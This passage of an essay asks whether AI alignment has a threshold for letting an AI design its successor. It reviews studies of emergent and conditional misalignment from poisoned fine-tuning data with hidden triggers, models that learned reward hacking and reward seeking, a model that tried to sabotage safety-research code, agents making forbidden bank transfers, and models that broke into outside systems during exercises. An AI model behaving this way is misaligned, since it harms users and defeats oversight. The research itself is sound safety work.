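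Greater competence may explain some of the remaining improvement, because the trained model also did better on graduate-level science questions and software engineering. The model may also have merely learned to behave well when a conversation looked like a test. Sixteen of the evaluations drew on data from real use, which should look less like a test, and the model improved on 14 of them, by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

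Training may also change how tightly traits are linked. OpenAI fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had been through the beneficial-trait training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Their scores on a health benchmark fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35, but on general alignment questions the trait-trained model lost only 0.07 while the other lost 0.46. Because the second model had no reinforcement learning at all, ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same protective effect as the trait training. Either way, the link between bad medical advice and wider misconduct can vary between language models.

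### Sharp changes during training

If alignment has a threshold, behavior might change suddenly when researchers add a little more bad data or train a little longer. Some experiments do show this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues deliberately misaligned a range of models, some by training only a tiny added component. The abstract reports that in every model they studied, an abrupt change inside the model, which they call a "phase transition," coincided with an abrupt change in behavior.

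Betley and colleagues saw a more gradual change. They tested a Qwen coding model every ten training steps as it learned to write insecure code. After about 40 steps it began to diverge from a model that was learning to write secure code, and the probability it gave to misaligned answers then rose steadily. The two findings need not conflict, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will switch suddenly when the probability of a bad answer passes that of a good one, even if both probabilities have been changing slowly.

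The share of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only at 75 percent for code, so even these two subjects had no common cutoff. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 percent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. Part of the apparent threshold may come from the grader, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it was bad enough to pass a cutoff.

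*Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports the clearest jump in a single trait. Student models received increasing numbers of poisoned examples designed to pass on sycophancy. Their sycophancy jumped at about 250 examples and then leveled off. Performance on tests that included truthfulness and safety instead declined steadily in most of the models, including most of the controls, so 250 examples was a threshold for sycophancy but not for alignment as a whole.

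Fine-tuning on good data can appear to work just as suddenly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent within 35 steps. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 percent, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code.

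*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such quick recoveries, which can depend on something as superficial as the length of the answers. In its experiments, too, a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment. The researchers then noticed that response lengths differed across their training data. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared, and the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

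OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiments can't show whether good data also has a threshold, because they tested only one amount, 5 percent. The jumps in the other experiments show how much data it takes to change a model's behavior on a test, not when a model is aligned enough to help build another. The toxic persona result suggests that a model can change internally well before its test behavior does. So an AI that cleaned its successor's training data only until tests stopped showing bad behavior could still leave enough bad data to shift the successor toward that behavior.

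## When alignment depends on the situation

A tire grips well on dry asphalt and badly on ice, and alignment may depend on the situation in the same way. If a system behaves well in one kind of situation and badly in another, its degree of alignment is a function, meaning a rule that gives a separate number for each situation. Regret, discussed earlier, also depends on the situation, since removing one option reversed the ranking of two AIs. To get a single number from such a function, someone has to pick one situation, average over many, or use the worst case.

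If an AI leaves some bad data in its successor's training set, the effects may appear only in situations that the tests leave out.

### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, deliberately built models with this fault. They wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20 percent poisonous fish recipes and asked it harmless questions in pairs, one ordinary and one with a link to fish or the sea. These are three of the eight pairs:

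| Question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Whom to invite from history to a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The bad answers went well beyond recipes. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of the researchers, gave the example of a suggestion to steal cargo from ships. The model showed no loss of accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness, so ordinary testing would have passed it. Where the model gave no bad answers in 800 (100 for each of the eight questions), the true rate could still be nearly 0.4 percent. The fishing-trip rate is more than twenty times that.

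The gap was wider when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even when trained on 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling the model to write its answer as Python text, the rate rose to 25.0 percent. With the same prompt, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time.

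OpenAI's researchers had seen misalignment only once bad code made up 75 percent of the training data. With the Python instruction, Dubiński and colleagues could detect misalignment at 5 percent, so the apparent cutoff depends on how people ask the test questions. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly as the share of insecure code grew, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

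These results also weaken a reassuring finding by Betley and colleagues, that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the user in each example had asked for insecure code. In the new study, GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples again did well on ordinary questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the user said the answer was for a class, as users had in the training examples. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 percent.

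Some triggers would be very hard to guess. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so the model is less likely to carry it over to normal use. Dubiński and colleagues tried this while training GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler. They added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But several prompts could bring the claim back, including one that told the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

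Further training on good data did more to fix the problem. The researchers took a GPT-4o model trained entirely on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on ordinary questions and to 0.41 percent with the Python instruction. In the original work on emergent misalignment, coding cues had raised the rate to 65 percent without this further training. Training can therefore remove almost all of a conditional fault, though testing with ordinary questions would not detect what was left.

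The researchers knew what they had put in the training data, so they knew which cues to try. A tester who had never seen the fish recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing trips. The experiments were also small and used deliberately bad data, so their rates don't show how many deployed models have such triggers. But the experiments do show that a model can behave well on ordinary questions and still misbehave broadly in other contexts.

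### Chat tests and agentic tests

A similar gap has appeared in more realistic training. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues summarize, models learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned. Anthropic then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which a model works through a task over many steps, usually with tools.

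Evans told Qureshi that when Anthropic had a model from this research help with real safety-research code, the model tried to sabotage the work. Helping with such code is close to the job people would give a first system that helps to align its successor, and it is very different from a chat test.

Access to tools may itself affect whether a model follows rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. When Llama 3.1 could only write text, it never advised breaking the rule. When it could make transfers, it made or attempted forbidden ones in 63 percent of plain requests. This comparison exaggerates the effect of tools, because a model without them cannot make a forbidden transfer. But even with tools, the rate varied widely, from 12 percent when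 the request described an emergency to 85 percent when it was ambiguous. The model, rule and tools were the same in both cases, so a single violation rate for Llama 3.1 would mostly reflect the mix of requests.

### What averages over people and problem areas hide

Some researchers put the situation into the definition itself. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, start with a population, which can include people and AI systems, and one problem area, such as shopping for food. Misalignment is the probability that two randomly chosen members have conflicting goals in that area. To combine several areas, they give more weight to those the members care about:

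score for a pair in one area = c × √(w₁ × w₂)

Here c is the probability that the pair's goals conflict, and w₁ and w₂ are how much each member cares about the area, from 0 to 1. The overall score averages this over all pairs and then over all areas.

One of their examples has a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. The customer wants cheap, convenient groceries and wants to avoid buying household goods on impulse, while the recommendation system tries to maximize the bill. Their figures give these scores:

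| Pair | Food | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommendation system | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommendation system | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The overall score, 0.26, doesn't describe either kind of shopping. A customer deciding whether to trust the system's advice about household goods needs the score for household goods, which is 0.70.

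Averaging over a population can hide a conflict almost completely. Suppose 99 people all share one goal, an AI has a goal that conflicts totally with theirs, and everyone cares about the area as much as possible. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, only the 99 that include the AI are in conflict, so misalignment is 0.02. If the population were just the AI and one of those people, misalignment would be 1. The formula measures how divided a population is, which can be very different from how well an AI fits what people want.

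The weights can also hide a conflict in the most important area. In another example, Kierans and colleagues consider a self-driving car and a pedestrian, with eight problem areas that range from hitting the pedestrian to driving at the wrong speed. If the two conflicted totally in all eight, their overall score would be only 0.21, because most of the areas carry little weight for either. The score for hitting the pedestrian alone would be 0.70. This car would pass if the limit were an overall score of 0.3.

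The scores for separate areas avoid some of these problems, and Kierans and colleagues want a model in which two agents can be aligned in one area and misaligned in another. The trouble comes from using the overall average to judge whether an AI is aligned enough for a particular job.

### From testing a model to judging a deployment

What people test also differs from what they deploy. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express this as

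B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behavior of the deployed system. M is the model's weights, S is what developers build around the model (such as its instructions, memory and tools), and C is the context, including the users, the task and who oversees it. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question directly to the model, while the other has the model first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The second system may catch a danger that the first misses, and testing the weights alone could not reveal this difference.

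This argument proves that people can't infer B from M without assuming something about S and C. It doesn't show how much B varies, and a very reliable model might behave well in nearly every deployment. To test this, Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small experiment with three models in four setups, with 15 conversations for each combination. Trained coders scored the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they helped users check those answers. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.42 in one setup and 2.00 in the setup with instructions to give this kind of help. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 in all four. The effect of the instructions depended on the model, so adding a fixed number of points to every model's score wouldn't account for it.

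They also audited 16 well-known benchmarks on eight aspects of how a system works with its users. None scored whether answers help users verify them, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the model reaches an answer. Drawing on real conversations didn't guarantee a realistic test. Chatbot Arena, in which people compare models' answers, earned partial credit on four of the eight aspects, but a benchmark built from its prompts earned partial credit on only one.

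The audit is strong evidence of what those benchmarks leave out, but its list of aspects comes mainly from research on how people use computers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a list drawn from other safety research would give different results. If a system will design its successor, people would also want to know whether it games its tests or hides its mistakes.

One objection is that only standard tests of models let developers compare their systems fairly. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers can hold the setup fixed and still study interactions, and that a convenient comparison may not answer the question people care about. They want developers to publish an "alignment profile" instead of a single score. It would report results for the model and for its interactions, show how these change with the setup, and state which deployments the evidence covers. A pass would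 then apply to a model with particular tools, instructions and oversight, so a developer who gave the same model new permissions would need new evidence.

### Average-case and worst-case thresholds

Even if people knew exactly how a system behaves in every situation, they would still have to decide what counts as good enough. Suppose system A acts acceptably in 99.9 percent of routine decisions but only 80 percent of rare ones, which make up 1 percent of the total. System B acts acceptably in 99.5 percent of both. A has the better average, because

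0.99 × 99.9% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 99.7%

Over 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are rare, the expected results are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in routine decisions | 9.9 | 49.5 |
| Failures in rare decisions | 20 | 0.5 |
| All failures | 29.9 | 50 |
| Chance of no failure in the rare decisions | About 1 in 5 billion | 61% |

The last row assumes that the decisions are independent. It uses a formula that Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply to large deployments. If the chances of failure are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

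1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For B this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. Assuming independence may overstate A's chance of failing at least once. If A either understood all the rare decisions or misunderstood all of them, it would have an 80 percent chance of no failure, compared with B's 61 percent. But it would also have a 20 percent chance of getting all 100 wrong.

An average-case threshold limits the failure rate over all decisions. If the limit is 0.4 percent, A passes and B fails. A worst-case threshold limits the failure rate in each kind of situation. If that limit is 1 percent, B passes and A fails. Which system passes depends on the choice of threshold, even though both thresholds are clearly defined.

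The choice between them depends on how much harm each failure does. If every failure does the same harm, A is better. If a rare failure does slightly more than twice the harm of a routine one, B is better. B would almost certainly fail at least once in its 9,900 routine decisions, so people should prefer it only if they can tolerate those failures.

A worst-case threshold also needs someone to sort situations into kinds. Suppose A fails every time in one recognizable fifth of the rare decisions and nowhere else. Counting that fifth as a separate kind lowers A's worst score from 80 percent to 0. Taken literally, the worst case is the worst input anyone could give a system, and probably no current language model would pass a strict threshold for that input.

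In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano draws a related distinction between low and high stakes. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to quickly corrupt their training or take control of resources from people.

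Under these conditions, people don't have to foresee every unusual situation. When a new kind of decision turns up, the system may handle it badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up. Christiano's formal goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that can depend on one decision, k is the delay before retraining catches up, and T is the number of decisions. If T becomes four times as large, this limit only doubles, so the permitted loss per decision halves. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for some simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar.

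If the stakes are low, A is the better choice, as long as people can find its rare failures and fix them. Christiano warns that a world of low-stakes decisions can still be dangerous if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, because things could get worse in thousands of small steps. If one failure could be irreversible, retraining would come too late, and A's average would do little to make up for the failure.

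How aligned an AI system has to be to design its successor depends partly on what people can still undo. If they keep the old system running, examine the successor thoroughly and can throw it away, a bad design decision wastes some time and computing power. If the successor goes straight into use and can resist correction, the same decision may be permanent.

### Why tests may rarely include successor design

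Today's tests mostly cover work that models already do, such as answering questions, writing code and using software. Designing a successor could take weeks and a great deal of computing power and would require access to real training systems, so developers can't easily rehearse it thousands of times. They can test pieces of it, as Anthropic did when nine copies of Claude worked on one alignment problem, but a short exercise gives a system fewer chances to make a lasting mistake.

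If one in 100,000 test cases involved designing a successor, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen cases would have about a 1 percent chance of including one. A developer might later have thousands of copies of the system work on its successor full-time, which would make a task that was rare in testing most of what the system did.

This change alone can reverse a ranking. A has a better average than B only while the decisions A handles badly make up less than about 2 percent of its decisions. If these are decisions about a successor and they grow to half of A's work, its average falls from 99.7 percent to about 90 percent while B's stays at 99.5, and a developer who chose A for its test average would have the wrong system for that work.

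Better statistics can help predict rare failures, but they help less when the kind of work changes. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, even when no bad answer had appeared yet, and used the riskiest prompts to predict what would happen with many more. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The models dated from 2024, but a larger limitation is that the method assumes the test prompts come from the same mix as the later ones, so extrapolating from a sample of chat conversations couldn't reveal the risks of designing a successor.

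Something similar has already happened with another unusual task. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. Yet when Anthropic simulated a similar situation, one model took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer ones did so about 30 percent of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems. Still, there were so few incidents mainly because the situation rarely arose. Anthropic's tests before release had never included it, and the company says that building tests that represent a model's behavior in real use remains an unsolved research problem.

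### A stable disposition behind varied conduct

Someone who thinks alignment is a single quantity can reply that one stable disposition may produce different behavior in different situations. A glass breaks when it falls on stone and survives a fall onto carpet, but it is equally fragile in both cases. An engineer could describe its fragility with one number, the force needed to break it.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Situationists doubt that character traits explain much, citing experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models by putting short, irrelevant stories before moral choices. In cases with a clear right answer, unpleasant stories lowered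 one small Llama model's probability of choosing it by an average of about 30 percentage points. But unpleasant stories never lowered any model's average by more than about 9 points compared with neutral ones, so most of the drop came from adding any story at all. The model may have been bad at ignoring extra text rather than unstable in its values.

A middle position treats a trait as a range of behavior around a stable level. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes this as

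Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where Y is behavior, τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. It cites a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74 percent of the variation in personality traits was within the same person. One occasion is then a poor guide to what someone is like, but an average can be a good one. If the other 27 percent or so reflects stable differences, two separate averages of 20 independent occasions each would have a correlation of about 0.88. The same could be true of language models, and it would be a good reason to take average alignment scores seriously. It wouldn't make them a guide to the worst situation.

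For τ to rank systems in every situation, they would all have to respond to each situation in the same way, so that the difference between any two systems was the same everywhere. But A is 0.4 percentage points better than B in routine decisions and 19.5 points worse in rare ones. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because A would still be ahead in one case and behind in the other. *Personas Are Not People* adds a term for how a particular person responds to a particular context. With a similar term for each AI system, the formula describes a function again, and τ is only one part of it.

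Variation in a model's behavior is not always a fault. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) compares language models in small talk, negotiation, survival planning and empathetic conversation, and suggests that differences in their apparent personality may be a sign of human-like flexibility. An aligned assistant should write insecure code for a teacher who needs an example and refuse to put it in a hospital's records system. Its behavior has to fit each situation equally well.

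The best support for the reply comes from models that learned to cheat. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. Afterward, the model seemed aligned in tests with no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving, but in other tests it took seriously harmful actions to get a high score. Its behavior varied greatly, but a single disposition to seek reward would explain most of it.

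*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a similar tendency across several tests. The researchers measured how far a model's behavior followed the grader's wishes when the user wanted something else. Training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating raised this measure from 29 to 83 percentage points in one model, but only from 0 to 7 in another. The researchers told the models what each party wanted through documents that never mentioned the particular tricks the models had learned, so the models had probably learned something broader.

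A disposition like this can be stable without placing the model on a single scale of alignment. "Behave well unless cheating would earn a higher score" is a rule about situations, and so is "behave well unless the conversation turns to the sea". Knowing the rule is more useful than knowing how well the model behaves on average, because people can then ask whether the next task will trigger the bad behavior. Designing a successor probably would trigger reward-seeking, since developers judge new models largely by test scores. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that their model sabotaged research, but a system that mainly seeks a high score could still favor a successor that does well on the tests over one that behaves well after them.

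## When alignment errors shrink or grow from one AI to the next

If an AI designs its successor, and that successor designs another, a fault in the first system could fade over the generations or get steadily worse. Nobody has yet measured which happens, but simple equations can show what kinds of threshold a chain of AI systems could have. The numbers in the equations for AI systems below are invented illustrations, not estimates of how real systems behave.

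### A threshold in a single error

Let e be a system's misalignment, with 0 for perfect alignment, and suppose its successor's misalignment is

e′ = e × (0.5 + e)

The 0.5 stands for ordinary checking, which on its own would halve any error. The added e stands for how much a misaligned designer weakens that checking. At e = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so the error stays the same. Smaller errors shrink with each generation, and larger ones grow.

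| Generation | Start at 0.40 | Start at 0.49 | Start at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.19 |

This is a true threshold, because a tiny difference at the start leads to opposite outcomes. The divergence would also be hard to notice in time. After three generations, the chains that started at 0.49 and 0.51 have each moved by only about 0.02, which a rough test of alignment could easily miss.

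The threshold depends on how well people check each generation. If better checking changed the multiplier to 0.3 + e, the threshold would rise to 0.7. If weaker checking changed it to 0.8 + e, the threshold would fall to 0.2. The same AI could therefore be aligned enough for one team of developers but not for another.

Each generation may also bring new mistakes, however good its designer is. Suppose every successor picks up an extra error of 0.05:

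e′ = e × (0.5 + e) + 0.05

The threshold then drops to about 0.36, and chains that start below it settle at an error of about 0.14 instead of 0. If the extra error is above 0.0625, there is no threshold, and errors grow without limit even when the first system is perfect.

### Two errors, and weights that nobody chose

Now suppose misalignment has two parts, an error of motive (m) and an error of judgment (k), and both affect the checking:

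m′ = m × (0.5 + m + 2k)

k′ = k × (0.5 + m + 2k)

Both errors shrink if m + 2k is below 0.5 and grow if it is above. The boundary is a straight line on a graph of m against k.

A system with m = 0.4 and k = 0 has the same total error, 0.4, as one with m = 0.1 and k = 0.3. For the first, which has only a motive error, m + 2k is 0.4, so the total falls to 0.36 in the next generation, then to 0.31, and eventually to zero. For the second, m + 2k is 0.7, so the total rises to 0.48, then 0.64, and keeps growing. A smaller total can even be worse. A system with m = 0.45 and no error of judgment is inside the basin, while one with k = 0.3 and perfect motives is outside it.

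When developers average trait scores, someone has to choose the weights, but in this example the process determines them. Judgment counts twice as much as motive because errors of judgment do twice as much harm to the checking, and any other ratio would put some starting points on the wrong side of the cutoff. So a scalar and a threshold both exist here, but adding up the errors without these weights gives the wrong scalar.

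The process could just as well produce a floor rule. Suppose each error interferes only with its own correction:

m′ = m × (0.5 + m)

k′ = k × (0.5 + 2k)

Both errors now fade only if m is below 0.5 and k is below 0.25. A system with m = 0.4 and k = 0.2 meets both conditions, but it would fail if the two errors shared a multiplier. Whether to average traits or set a separate minimum for each therefore depends partly on how errors spread, a factual question that experiments on successors could in principle answer.

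### A threshold in the process

In some processes, the size of the starting error makes no difference to whether errors eventually fade. Suppose each of a successor's errors is a weighted sum of its designer's:

m′ = 0.6m + 0.5k

k′ = 0.2m + 0.7k

The 0.2 is the rate at which a designer's bad motives become bad judgment in its successor. Whatever mixture of errors the first system has, the proportions settle after a few generations, here at about 74 parts judgment error for every 100 parts motive error. In the next generation, motive error falls from 100 to 97 and judgment error from 74 to about 72. Both shrink by 3 percent, and they keep shrinking at that rate in later generations.

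An eigenvalue of the process is a number that multiplies every part of some mixture equally, as 0.97 does here. The process has another eigenvalue, about 0.33, but its effect soon dies out, so the long-run outcome depends on the largest one. All errors fade if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and they generally grow if it is above 1.

Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases the largest eigenvalue to about 1.04, so errors grow unless both start at zero. The tipping point is 0.24, where the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1.

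This threshold depends on the process that produces each new AI, not on how well aligned the first one is. At 0.2, errors fade over the generations even if the first system starts with ten times the error, though that system might do a great deal of damage before they do. At 0.3, starting with a tenth of the error only delays the trouble. Unless the first system were perfectly aligned, people would have to ask whether the checks between generations are good enough.

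Early results can be misleading about which side of this threshold a chain is on. At 0.2, a chain that starts with both errors at 0.1 sees its motive error rise to 0.11 in the next generation, even though both errors will eventually disappear. At 0.3, a chain that starts with m = 0.4 and k = 0 seems to improve at first, as its total error drops from 0.40 to 0.36. The total stays there for one more generation and then climbs. The changes are also slow. Errors take about 23 generations to halve with an eigenvalue of 0.97, and about 17 to double with one of 1.04.

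Real processes might behave like this only while errors are small. The rule e × (0.5 + e) is almost the same as 0.5e when e is tiny, so it has an eigenvalue of 0.5 near perfect alignment. Eigenvalues can therefore show whether perfect alignment has a basin around it, but the basin's size depends on what happens to larger errors.

### Zubov's theorem

With more traits and messier rules, the boundary could have almost any shape. A theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov shows that a single number can still describe it.

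Zubov's original theorem is about processes that change continuously over time. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, state it for a smooth enough process with a stable resting point, meaning that anything that starts close enough to the point stays close and ends up there. For AI systems, the resting point would be zero error. An open region around it is exactly the basin of attraction if and only if there are two continuous functions on the region, W and Ψ, that meet these conditions:

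- W is 0 at the resting point and between 0 and 1 everywhere else in the region.
- Ψ is 0 at the resting point and positive everywhere else in the region.
- Away from the resting point, neither function gets arbitrarily close to 0.
- W approaches 1 at the edge of the region.
- As the process runs, W changes at the rate −Ψ × (1 − W).

The last condition makes W fall all the way to the resting point, rather as height falls for a marble rolling into a bowl.

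AI systems succeed one another in steps, and Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, prove a version for processes of that kind. Applied to successors, it needs three conditions. A small change in a designer's errors must not make its successor's errors jump, a designer with no errors must produce a successor with none, and errors close to zero must fade at least as fast as some fixed percentage per generation. One can then add up the squared errors of the first system and all its descendants, with a positive weight on each, and call the total V. The score is

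W = 1 − exp(−V)

where exp(−V) is about 2.718 to the power −V. If the errors fade, V is finite and W is below 1. If they don't, V is infinite and W is 1.

Under the rule e × (0.5 + e), with every weight set to 1, W is 0.015 when e starts at 0.1, 0.40 when it starts at 0.4, and 0.84 when it starts at 0.49. W is 1 for every starting value of 0.5 or more.

Serry and colleagues also want a process to stay within safe limits on its way to the resting point, so they make the weight infinite for any state outside those limits. A single violation then makes W equal to 1. This matters for AI because one badly misaligned generation could do irreversible harm even if its descendants would have been fine. If a motive error above 0.105 would be disastrous, the chain that starts with both errors at 0.1 would fail when its motive error rises to 0.11, even though its errors would eventually have faded.

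So if a process meets these conditions, there is a scalar with a true threshold, however many traits alignment has. The scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling the weight of errors of judgment in V would change which of two systems in the basin scores better, but not which systems are in the basin. Regret, by contrast, had a meaningful scale, but someone had to choose the cutoff.

The theorem is much less helpful for finding the threshold. To calculate V for a new AI, people would have to know how its errors would pass through an endless line of successors. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015), a survey, explains that a suitable function always exists for a resting point that is stable in a slightly stronger sense. But *Methods for determination and approximation of the domain of attraction* notes that applying Zubov's theorem can implicitly require knowing the basin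 already.

Even when the equations are known, a computer may not be able to verify the whole basin. Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate W and then checked the results with software. In many of their examples, the verified region stopped well short of W = 1. *Data-Driven Domain of Attraction Estimation via Convergent Koopman-Zubov Approximation* (2026) estimates a related function from data, which would suit a process whose equations nobody knows. But that requires observations of the process, and people have seen very few AI systems design their successors, let alone long chains of successors that went wrong.

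### Fractal boundaries

A boundary can also be so intricate that knowing the starting point quite precisely doesn't help. Suppose people can measure a system's errors only to within some margin ε. Any system closer to the boundary than that is undecided, because it could be on either side. As ε shrinks, the share of undecided systems shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^u

where u is the uncertainty exponent. For a smooth boundary, u is 1, so halving the margin halves the number of undecided cases.

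A fractal boundary, like an idealized coastline, shows new twists and folds at every scale, and its u is below 1. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) explains that halving the margin can leave almost as many cases undecided as before. If u is 0.1, halving the margin removes only about 7 percent of the undecided cases. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) calculates that with this exponent, cutting the undecided share to a tenth requires measurements 10 billion times as precise.

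Very simple processes can have boundaries like this. In *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, Lamb and Le (2025) studied a step-by-step model of two identical nerve cells, with only four variables in total. Each cell fires regularly on its own, but when linked, the two settle into either a regular pattern or a chaotic one, depending on where they start. The boundary between the two sets of starting points is fractal.

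A wide basin can still have a complicated edge. *Basin entropy* (2016) describes basins that stay the same size while their boundaries change from smooth to fractal. In the extreme case of a "riddled" basin, every successful start has failing starts arbitrarily close to it. The conditions of Serry and colleagues rule out riddled basins because they guarantee every start in the basin some room for error, though that room may be small and the edge may not be smooth.

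There is some evidence of fractal boundaries in AI training, though not in alignment. For *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), Sohl-Dickstein trained tiny networks, most with 272 adjustable numbers, while varying settings such as how fast each layer learns. Training converged with some settings and diverged with others. The boundary between these two groups of settings was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one with noise from randomly selecting the training data. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports fractal-like boundaries for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

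These boundaries separate training settings, so they don't show how a system's misalignment affects its successor. Sohl-Dickstein also expects parts of the boundary to be smooth. But he observes that the settings that work best are usually close to the edge of instability, so a search for good performance tends to lead there. If the same were true of succession, developers who looked for the most capable successor could end up near a boundary they can't see.

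A fractal boundary would still be a threshold, with every system on one side or the other, but people couldn't use it as a pass mark. They would have to keep systems well inside the basin, which would be possible only if some part of it were free of these folds.

### Whether alignment has a basin at all

Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible AI will build more corrigible successors. His argument combines two claims. The first is that a corrigible AI will correct small drifts away from corrigibility, which in the equations means that the largest eigenvalue near zero error is below 1. The second is that an AI with a half-right idea of corrigibility will improve on it, which also requires the boundary between shrinking and growing errors to be far from zero error.

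The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI would reliably correct even small drifts. An AI that keeps learning and rethinking its ideas can change in perhaps a million different ways, and a basin exists only if something pulls the AI back from every one of them. The more ways it can change, the less likely this is. For example, if each of 1,000 kinds of drift independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being correctable, the chance that all of them were would be 37 percent. With 10,000 kinds, it would be about 0.005 percent.

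Links between traits can make errors grow from one AI to the next, even when checking removes half of the error on each trait. Suppose a successor inherits the remaining half, plus 1 percent of its designer's error on every other trait. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.5 + 0.01 × (n − 1) for n traits. With 10 traits it is 0.59, and errors fade quickly. It reaches 1 at 51 traits, and with more than that, errors grow.

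Other researchers replied that the many requirements are not independent. The lowest point of a valley must have higher ground in every direction, which amounts to infinitely many requirements, yet valleys are common because the same geological processes shape all the slopes. Similarly, an AI that understands corrigibility and wants to keep it has the same reason to resist every kind of drift. An intelligent agent also chooses many of its own changes, so those changes are not random.

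This reply shows why the probabilities can't simply be multiplied, but it doesn't show that the common cause exists. Byrnes accepts that a single argument could cover every direction, but he doesn't think anyone has found one. Developers have no measure of corrigibility that they could use to train a system to have more of it, so they would have to rely on the AI to monitor itself. Some changes could damage that monitoring or the AI's idea of what corrigibility is.

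Byrnes gives an example of how this might happen. An AI devoted to its supervisor learns how much the supervisor loves a friend and starts to care about the friend too. It then decides to always help the supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt the friend. The AI is no longer fully corrigible, though the exception seems harmless and may never matter. One reply was that any goal can drift in this way and that smarter agents are better at keeping their goals stable. Byrnes answered that an AI might become dangerous before it is smart enough to keep its goals stable.

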